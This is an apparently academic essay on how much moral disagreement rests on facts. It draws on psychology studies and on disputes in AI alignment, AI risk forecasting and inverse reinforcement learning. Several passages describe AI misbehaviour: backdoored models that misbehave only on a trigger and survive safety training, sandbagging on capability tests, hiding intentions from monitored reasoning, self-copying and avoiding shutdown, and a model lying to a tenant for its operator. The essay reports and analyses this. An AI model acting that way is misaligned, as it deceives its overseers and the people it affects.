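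The students had reason to be more sceptical of the study that contradicted their views. If we read in a study that a stone floated, we should doubt the study before we change our minds about stones. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, but thought the students were wrong to then count the study they had accepted as new support for their original view. A student who has discounted half of the evidence because it conflicts with her beliefs shouldn't let the other half make her more confident.

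Whether executions deter murder is a technical question, and it has an answer even if people stubbornly misread the evidence. So when people stubbornly resist a moral argument, that doesn't show that the moral question has no answer.

### When values shape beliefs about facts

The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013) found that people's moral views also affect what they believe about the facts. The more wrong participants thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This was true of imaginary dilemmas and real policies, including the death penalty. People with stronger moral convictions fitted their factual beliefs to their moral views more closely.

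A correlation like this could also arise because people form their moral views from what they believe about consequences. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either morally right or morally wrong in itself. Neither essay gave information about costs or benefits, but reading one still changed what participants believed about them.

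This makes it harder to estimate how much moral disagreement rests on facts. Suppose a poll finds that most opponents of the death penalty doubt that it deters, and most supporters believe that it does. They may mainly disagree about deterrence, as Vavova suggested, but their moral views may also have shaped their beliefs about it. If Daniel doubts that executions deter because he thinks they are wrong, proving to him that they deter may not change his moral view. He might accept the proof and rely on another objection, such as the risk of executing innocent people.

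### Correcting mistakes

A better test is to correct a mistake and see whether the attitude that seemed to depend on it changes. In 1972, the American judge Thurgood Marshall thought that most people knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they were better informed, unless they supported it as retribution.

Thurgood Marshall predicted that people who were informed about the death penalty would oppose it, unless they supported it for retribution. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1976 on 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. Support fell among those who read about how executions work in practice and whether they deter crime, but it fell much less among those who strongly favoured retribution. Robert Bohm and colleagues later followed students who took a college course on the death penalty. The students' support fell during the course but had moved back towards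 its original level a few years later.

These results fit what we would expect of Ruth, whose response to evidence about deterrence depends on whether she cares about saving lives or about giving people the punishment they deserve. The students' return to their earlier views is harder to interpret. They may have forgotten what they learned, or they may have agreed with their teacher only while he was grading them.

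Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) gave about 4,000 Americans information about inequality and taxation. The information made them much more likely to call inequality a serious problem but had little effect on most of their views about policy. The exception was the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. Support for it more than doubled among people who learned that only a tiny fraction of estates are large enough to owe it. Many had presumably opposed the tax because they thought ordinary families paid it, so their disagreement with its supporters was largely technical.

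Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and those who overestimate most tend to be most hostile to immigration. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) reported seven experiments in which they told people the true figure. This corrected their estimates but did little to change their attitudes. When a correction has no effect on an attitude, we learn only that the attitude didn't depend on that mistake. The hostility might have come from people's values or from other mistaken beliefs, such as beliefs about crime or wages. Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal (2020) gave Americans five statistics covering immigrants' characteristics as well as their numbers, and participants became more favourable to immigrants.

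### A class on eating meat

Students can hear much more of the case for a moral view in a discussion class than in a short survey. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

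The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. The figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. So at least some students did more than give the answer their teachers seemed to want.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer say it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. In a follow-up study with 730 students, half watched a film that included scenes from factory farms, and the film made no detectable difference to their opinions. This makes it less likely that horrifying footage did more than the argument, and more likely that the reading and discussion mattered. The students may still have been responding to what their classmates or teaching assistants thought.

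Even if the argument did persuade them, it may have done so partly by giving them new facts. Many people don't know how factory farms treat animals, and a student who already thought cruelty wrong could change her mind about chicken nuggets without changing her values. This part of the argument would not apply to Nora's lamb. The researchers could learn more by teaching another class an equally skilful defence of eating meat. If students moved as far in that direction, we would learn little about which argument was better. If they moved only towards vegetarianism, that would be some evidence that the arguments for it were stronger, though students who already felt guilty about eating meat might react the same way.

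### Persuasion by AI

Researchers can use AI systems to run this kind of experiment on a large scale, because they can tell the same system to argue for either side. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, try to talk more than 2,000 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers found that the conversations worked mainly because of the facts and evidence the model gave. When they told it to persuade people without these, it had little success.

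This is encouraging for factual disagreements, but AI can persuade people of falsehoods too. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model without its usual safeguards was about as effective at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

Political disagreements mix facts with values. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models, covering 707 issues and 19 models in all. The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, and less persuasive when they tried to connect a policy to the listener's own moral values. This might suggest that people's political views depend heavily on their beliefs about the facts, though the versions that persuaded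 people most also tended to make more false claims, so many people may have changed their minds for bad reasons. The study also didn't separate the factual part of each issue from the moral part.

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans trolley dilemmas, which fix the facts and leave only a moral question, along with advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgements tended to match the advice, and most said they would have made the same judgement without it. Since ChatGPT could move them in either direction, their final judgements are poor evidence about whether the sacrifice is right.

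Researchers can't repeat Costello and colleagues' conspiracy theory test on a moral question like the trolley problem. The original study could tell a model to make only accurate claims about conspiracies because there were independent ways to check accuracy. Telling it to make only correct moral claims would require first deciding whether killing one person to save five is right, which is McGrath's difficulty again. Researchers could still require the model to avoid factual errors, contradictions and flattery, and then compare how well it argued for each side. If one side kept winning under those rules, that would be some evidence that it had the better reasons.

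### Why nobody has measured radical disagreement

A radical disagreement is one that would survive the correction of every mistake, and no study has come close to correcting them all. Brandt asked his informants only about the beliefs he could think of, and the students in Riverside had a single discussion about eating meat. People who still disagree afterward may be misinformed or biased in ways nobody noticed.

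Researchers would also need to agree on what counts as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think emotion distorts moral judgement, but others think it sometimes helps people judge well. If Ruth stopped supporting executions after the shock of watching one, researchers would have to decide whether shock had clouded her judgement or improved it. Pölzler (2017), in *Can the empirical sciences contribute to the moral realism/anti-realism debate?*, notes that claims about what people ought to believe are themselves normative, so psychologists can't establish them from data alone. He still thinks science can contribute to the debate if it is combined with normative premises. Psychologists could, for example, report how much disagreement remains if strong emotion counts as a mistake and how much if it doesn't.

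Philosophers are not a good substitute for ideal judges either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, affected their judgements about the cases and which general principles they accepted afterwards. The order of the cases is no reason to accept or reject a principle, so some disagreement among philosophers must come from influences they would not defend.

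It is also unclear how to measure the share of moral disagreement that would survive. Boespflug's respondents agreed on most of about a hundred questions, but he chose the questions. Adding fifty about slavery and torture would have raised the proportion on which ethicists agree, while asking about fifty puzzles from recent journals would probably have lowered it. Counting people instead of questions, or giving more weight to disagreements that affect more lives, could each give a different figure.

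Suppose researchers tried anyway. They recruited a thousand pairs of people like Ruth and Daniel, corrected every factual error they could find, and paid each pair to discuss the death penalty for a year. At the end, 300 pairs still disagreed. The share of disagreements that were radical could be lower than 30%, since further discussion might settle some of the 300, or higher, since some of the other 700 pairs may have agreed because one person was more forceful or the other got tired of arguing. To find out, the researchers would have to judge which pairs had agreed for good reasons, and they might disagree about that just as Ruth and Daniel did.

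## Which disagreements about AI alignment are about values?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as intended or as they should. These aims conflict whenever somebody intends something bad, so people can disagree about what alignment is before they disagree about how to achieve it. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides the work into two parts. The technical part is to build systems that reliably follow a given set of values, and the normative part is to decide which values those should be. If the parts were independent, we could easily sort disagreements about alignment into technical and normative ones.

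### Can the values wait?

Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the view that the technical and philosophical problems of alignment are independent. On this view, engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people choose afterwards. Thermostats work like this, since an engineer can build one without knowing how warm its owner likes the house.

Gabriel doubts that AI systems suit all moral views equally well. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as it can. This fits utilitarianism, which also aims at a maximum, better than it fits other moral views. Some of those views say that people need only enough of certain goods, but a system that maximises would keep pursuing more.

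Rights are even harder to build into rewards. Suppose engineers give a medical system one point for each life it saves and subtract a hundred if it kills a healthy man for his organs. The system will still kill him if his organs would save 102 people. The engineers could forbid the killing outright, but Gabriel notes that they would have to specify every such constraint in advance, and that systems trained this way tend to respect constraints only approximately.

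He concludes only that the methods engineers use may influence which values they can build in. Part of his case is now out of date. He thought Kant's theory would be especially hard to encode because a system would have to understand what a reason is, which few systems in 2020 could do. Dung describes a later method, constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. People can write a principle about rights as easily as one about happiness. But the method ends with reinforcement learning, so developers still have to check whether the model respects the right or merely earns a high score in most cases.

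Whether the simple thesis is true is a technical question. Engineers could train one system to maximise happiness and another to respect rights, then measure how reliably each does so. If the first method worked much better, a developer who chose it purely for its reliability would also be favouring one side of a moral dispute. Gabriel therefore thinks that if people want AI to be compatible with many moral views, they may have to deliberately design it that way. He adds that a system that learns values from people's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose whose behaviour it learns from.

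### Values inside the experiments

Dung argues that values also affect the experiments of researchers who think they are working only on the technical part. He calls a science strongly value-laden if its results are uncertain, errors would matter a great deal to society, and many of its central claims are "mixed". The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim mixed if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is mixed because nobody can test it without deciding what well-being is.

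"This training method makes models more aligned" is also a mixed claim. In the most common method, human raters rank a language model's answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that such training made large models more capable as well as better aligned. Dung points out that the finding about alignment depends on whether the raters were right about what is helpful. People may give long, nuanced answers low ratings because reading them takes effort, even though they often help more. If so, a model that pleases its raters is less aligned than it seems, and alignment is harder than the study suggests.

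Researchers could avoid this problem by claiming only that training makes models more helpful in the raters' opinion. That would be a technical claim, and readers who disagreed with the raters could take their disagreement into account. Dung's main reply is that researchers don't usually write this way. None of the experimental studies he discusses describes any of its assumptions as ethical in its abstract. Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" for the raters to interpret, and said that ethical expertise would help determine how AI should behave. But they didn't present their main results as depending on the raters' values.

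This criticism concerns how researchers report their work, and most of their disagreements could still be technical. If two researchers disagree about whether a model is harmless, they can check whether they disagree about what it will say or about whether saying it does harm. The reporting still matters because companies decide which models to release partly by whether researchers consider them aligned. A company that doesn't know whose judgement the word "aligned" reflects may mistake an opinion about what is harmful for an experimental finding.

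Dung also argues that alignment researchers face a great deal of inductive risk. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when the user's request contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training sometimes failed to remove this behaviour. Two developers could accept this result and still disagree about whether safety training is good enough for their own models, like the two regulators who agreed about a drug's risk but not about releasing it.

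### Rival ideals and rival forecasts

Dung's argument might suggest that disputes among alignment researchers are mostly moral. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of them also reflect different beliefs about what is likely to happen. They distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment:

- **Task reliability:** the system does what its developers or users want.
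- **Social judiciousness:** it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as discrimination or misinformation.
- **Takeover avoidance:** it doesn't pursue harmful aims of its own, which a very capable system might do in ways that people could no longer stop.

These ideals can conflict. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce this. Researchers who worry about takeover may object, because a model that knows more about the world and its own situation might also be better at deceiving the people who supervise it.

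Jha and colleagues argue that such conflicts are about facts as well as values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they say, so researchers who put other ideals first must think that a takeover is implausible. Some critics do say this. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has called such concerns "ridiculously overblown".

This explains a large part of the dispute, but "must" is too strong. A researcher who thinks a takeover has a 2% chance might still work on biased policing software, because she thinks people suffering an injustice now have a stronger claim on her help. Jha and colleagues' account allows for such a case, since they trace the conflicts to differences in values as well as in expected dangers.

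*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by mapping the arguments that prominent AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast about human extinction, jobs and personal relationships. Their disagreements seemed to be mainly about causes, predictions, and what intelligence and control are, rather than about morality. But a guest who would accept some risk to other people's lives for faster progress may prefer to argue that the risk is small. Liu and Ditto's experiments on the death penalty also suggest that people's moral views can shape their factual beliefs, so even a sincere forecast may depend partly on values.

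### An attempt to close the gap

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far people who disagreed about AI risk could narrow their differences, and it described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. This one had eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. Everyone in the concerned group was also an expert in a relevant field, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

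For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, talked and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
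| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Even this small change was partly unrelated to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change their forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over the possible answers. A surprising answer could have a much larger effect. The institute points out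 that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that they expect to bring them together, because if one existed they would probably disagree less already.

None of this shows that the dispute was about values. Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and they disagreed mainly about facts: when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

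The groups also disagreed about what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. This disagreement resembles the astronomers' disagreement about how to weigh Kuhn's criteria. It makes the question harder to answer, but the question is still factual rather than moral.

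Even waiting until 2100 might not settle which group made the better forecast. In their final forecasts, the sceptics gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the concerned group gave it 20%. If there were no catastrophe, the concerned group could say that they had given that outcome an 80% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end up only about 56% confident in the sceptics' forecast.

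People can also share values while disagreeing about the facts, which is the reverse of Ruth and Daniel's position. One sceptic said that a 1% risk would be high, and another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. If everyone in the project had thought this, they could have agreed on policy as long as all their forecasts were above 1%.

Most of the project's questions will not have answers until 2030, but the institute has checked some forecasts from the larger 2022 tournament that led to the project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% among experts. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, an outcome to which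 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, although these results alone might seem to favour the more worried side. People's accuracy was also unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The evidence so far gives little reason to trust either side's long-term forecasts over the other's.

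### Four disputes with the data agreed

We can find the value disagreement in a dispute about AI as we did with the death penalty, by imagining that both sides accept all the data.

| Dispute | What data could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular model deceive its testers? | Whether it behaves differently when it detects a test | What counts as deceiving someone |
| How much risk is acceptable at release? | How likely the model is to cause harm, how much, and what good it would do | What risks a company may impose on people, and for what benefits |
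| How fast should people develop AI? | How dangerous AI is, how quickly it is getting safer, and what it could do for wealth and health | How much wealth, longer lives and future generations matter compared with the risk of extinction |
| Should a model obey its operator or protect third parties? | How well it recognises harm, and what happens when it disobeys | What people owe to the operator and to those whom the model affects |

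Whether a model deceives its testers is almost entirely a technical question, though it can be very hard to answer. Suppose a model does badly on a test of whether it could help someone hack a bank. It may lack the ability or be hiding it, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers could train it briefly on similar problems and see whether its score jumps. But Hubinger and colleagues' models misbehave only when a trigger is present, so testers who didn't know about the trigger could test one for months and find nothing wrong. Jha and colleagues mention the concern that training a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning might teach it to hide them.

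Some people would say that a model can't deceive anyone because it has no goals or beliefs. Whether they are right depends on facts about minds and on what "deceive" means, not on what is good. If two testers agree that the model answers wrongly whenever it detects a test and correctly otherwise, they have the same reason not to trust its score, whatever they call its behaviour.

The dispute about release is more about values. Suppose a company and its critic agree that a new model would save ten lives a year by giving good medical advice, and that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody would use it to cause a disaster that kills 500 people. The expected number of deaths is five a year, so the company says that releasing the model would save more people than it would kill. The critic replies that the patients chose to use the model, while the victims of a disaster would have had no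 say. They could not settle whether consent matters this much by estimating the ten lives or the 1% more precisely. Better safeguards might still end their dispute. If the chance of a disaster fell to one in a million, the critic might accept the release without changing her view of consent.

### How fast should people develop AI?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built a model in which people can agree about the risks of AI but reach opposite conclusions about how long to use it. He supposes that AI would make consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that each year of using it would carry a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says he made up this risk to illustrate the trade-off. For simplicity, society chooses how many years' worth of growth and risk to take, experiences all of it at once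 and, if it survives, consumes the same amount every year afterwards.

The model works as follows:

1. After *T* years of growth at rate *g*, consumption is *e*^(*gT*) times what it was. If the yearly risk is *δ*, the chance of surviving is *e*^(−*δT*).
2. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today.
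3. One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as *δv* is no greater than *g*. People should therefore stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*, which is 10% divided by 1%, or 10.
4. As people get richer, extra money adds less to their lives, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on a number called *γ* (gamma).

If *γ* is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being cannot exceed a fixed limit. Let *c* be consumption, with today's level set at 1. The value of a year of life, *v*, is then 6 + ln *c* in the first case and 7*c* − 1 in the second. For *v* to reach 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of about 55 in the first case but only 1.57 in the second.

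| | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of using AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Final consumption, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Total risk of ending humanity | 33% | 4% | 2% |

Two people who agree about every risk and benefit can still disagree about when to stop. After the equivalent of ten years, someone with a *γ* of 1 would advise continuing for another thirty, while someone with a *γ* of 2 would say people should already have stopped.

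They would also disagree about a single gamble. Suppose AI had an 80% chance of making everyone 55 times richer and a 20% chance of killing everyone. In Jones's formulas, well-being today is 6 for either value of *γ*, and the dead have a well-being of 0. With a *γ* of 1, becoming 55 times richer raises well-being to 10, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and people should take it. With a *γ* of 2, well-being rises only to 6.98, so the gamble is worth about 5.6 and people should refuse. Well-being can't rise above 7 when *γ* is 2, so even infinite wealth could not justify a risk of death above one in seven.

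However, this disagreement disappears if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%. Then *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, whether *γ* is 1, 2 or 3. New evidence about the risk could therefore end the dispute without changing anyone's values.

The value of *γ* is also partly a factual question. Economists can estimate it from how much people pay for insurance or how they choose between safe and risky investments. But those choices show how people weigh gains and losses in their own lives, not how a government should weigh greater wealth for some people against the lives of others who would rather not take the risk.

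Jones found that his model accepts much larger risks if AI also helps people live longer, because longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his analysis on this benefit. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and Nick Bostrom supposes that it could cure ageing. People now have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. So if *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

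(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

In a later version of the model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Bostrom suggests it may often be best to develop AI quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it.

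These results depend on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting 50 years would reduce this to 10%. If people die at a constant rate and have 40 more years to live on average, about 29% of those alive today would live to see the later launch. Each person alive today could expect about 1,120 more years of life if the launch happened now, compared with about 390 if it happened in 50 years.

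An impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might live in the future. Waiting raises the chance that humanity survives the launch from 80% to 90%. If nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime, and vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now, this gain could outweigh everything that existing people lose by waiting. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from this perspective. So two people who accept both risk estimates could give opposite advice because they disagree about whether future people count. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that finding the best timing overall would also require considering other important factors.

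Some of Bostrom's opponents may disagree with him mainly about facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on developing superintelligence, think it would almost certainly kill everyone. If Bostrom put the risk at 99%, he too would have to reject an immediate launch under his simplest model. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom may also disagree mainly about facts, although in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent", which sounds like a moral objection. He is objecting to acceleration in present circumstances, and at 58 he worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. Someone who cared only about people alive today could also oppose acceleration if they thought a few more years of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

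### Obedience and third parties

Suppose a landlord uses an AI model to answer emails from prospective tenants. One of them has asthma and asks whether the flat has ever had mould. The landlord has told the model to say no, but the model has access to a surveyor's report that describes mould in the bedroom. The model could obey, refuse to answer, or tell her the truth.

A model that lies to a tenant because its operator wants it to is aligned if alignment means doing what the operator intends, but it may be badly misaligned if alignment means acting as the model should. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we can't say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. He compares AI systems to agents such as employees, who act on behalf of others and may not do what those people want. An AI system may fail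 in this way because it has the wrong objective or because people can't see what it is doing. But even a system that does its job openly and almost perfectly can be misaligned with the people it affects, if it serves somebody else's goals at their expense.

Facts matter here too. Suppose that when models disobey to protect somebody, they have misunderstood the situation one time in three. For example, the surveyor's report might be about another flat, or the landlord might have removed the mould. Someone could want models to obey only because of this error rate, and would change her mind if it were one in a thousand. She might also accept a model that refuses to answer but object to one that contacts the tenant, because a mistaken refusal usually does less damage.

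Others would not change their minds. One person may think the landlord is entitled to a tool that follows his instructions, as his word processor does, and that the courts should deal with him if he lies. Another may think a company that sells a model has a duty to the people the model talks to, and must not let customers use it to deceive them about their health. They could agree about how often the model makes mistakes, how ill the tenant would become and how rarely landlords end up in court, and still disagree about what the model should do.

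LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, in which institutions have to keep deciding which goals AI systems serve and the people affected need ways to challenge those decisions. He is right that engineers can't resolve the landlord's case by building a more capable model. But institutions can also make bad decisions. If a housing authority run by landlords approved the lie after tenants had every opportunity to object but lost the vote, the model could follow the official rules and the woman with asthma would still move into a flat with mould in the bedroom.

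## Can an AI system learn what to value by observing people?

The company that sells the landlord's model could try to avoid deciding how the model should treat the tenant. Its engineers could build a system that infers what people care about from what they do and say, instead of writing down values themselves. What people care about is a factual question, so if this worked, a technical method could replace at least part of the argument about values.

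### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose the reward in advance. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward for scrambling an egg is much harder to write down. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If a cyclist regularly rides an extra kilometre to avoid a hill, the system infers that she minds the hill more than the extra distance.

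In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Even if people always choose well, more than one reward can fit what they do. Suppose a driver takes the High Street to work every day. A system could infer that she gains 5 points by turning into the High Street and loses 5 points by leaving it. The two cancel out on every trip, so no record of her trips could show that these values are wrong. But if the council rebuilds the junction so that the same turning leads onto a bypass, the system would expect her to take the bypass for the extra 5 points, even if it made her late. *A Lecture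 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the general form of this ambiguity, which remains even if the system knows exactly where every road leads.

More data can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals her rewards up to a constant, which makes no difference to her choices. Here, the system could watch what the driver does after the council rebuilds the junction. So far the problem is an ordinary technical one, but the proof assumes that the system already knows how she turns her goals into choices.

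### Three explanations for a cup of tea

People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a system could work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. They call whatever turns her goals into actions her "planner", which includes all her biases and mistakes.

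Suppose Clara always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three combinations of a reward and a planner explain this:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values more |
| She likes coffee better and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values less |
| She doesn't care and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever its value |

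Watching Clara for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. If she takes coffee when the tea is cold, all three explanations still fit: she dislikes cold tea, she loves cold tea and chooses badly again, or her habit has an exception. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also something she chooses. If she always chose badly, she might say "I prefer tea" because she prefers coffee.

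Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

If a robot that has to bring Clara a drink can't rule out any explanation, either tea or coffee might be the worst choice. Tossing a coin would halve the expected loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible one.

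Astronomers also face rival explanations of the same observations, and often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument is as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward gives the person's behaviour. So a program for any explanation that fits can be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
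2. A program for the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become any of the three explanations in the table. For the first, the extra lines say that whatever she does is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.
3. So all three are among the simplest explanations.
4. For any explanation, reversing both the reward and the planner takes a few more lines and predicts the same behaviour. So simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

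The first explanation may well be right about Clara and tea, but it becomes absurd if we apply it to everything she does. If she mistook salt for sugar and ruined her tea, it would imply that she wanted salty tea.

### What the proof leaves open

Unlike the one-line proof, Armstrong and Mindermann's results about simplicity depend on the programming language. They hold only if the language can briefly express steps such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign". Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first.

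Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this conjecture without proving it, partly because nobody has an exact definition of "reasonable". But their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. A preference for simpler explanations would count against a complex reasonable explanation, and even a simple one would only tie with the absurd ones.

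Their theorem concerns behaviour, so it also doesn't prove that nobody can know what Clara wants. We might learn more by finding out how she reaches her decisions. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She might want his money and be judging from the cards that she will win. Or she might be in love with him, want him to win, and be judging from his confidence that he will. We could tell which if we could read the procedure in her head, but we would still need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

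People often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as rational behaviour. They see their result as an instance of Hume's point about "is" and "ought". The comparison is only partly apt, because whether Clara likes tea is a fact about her. But her behaviour doesn't provide a standard for deciding which of her choices are mistakes.

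### Adding assumptions

The most common reply is to assume that people are roughly rational. In the usual version, they choose an option with a probability proportional to *e*^*v*, where *v* is its value to them. If Clara took tea nine times out of ten, tea would be worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than coffee. The assumption rules out the other two explanations, since someone who liked coffee better would usually take coffee, and someone who didn't care would take each drink half the time. But it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone smokes every morning and regrets it every evening, the system will infer that she values smoking highly.

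The assumption also fails while people are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how much a system can infer from such people, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. If we assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, a system can learn that thrillers are her favourite, but no method can guarantee that it will also learn how much she likes the other kinds. If we assume instead that she makes random errors of the usual kind and that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, the system can learn how much she likes each kind of film relative to the others.

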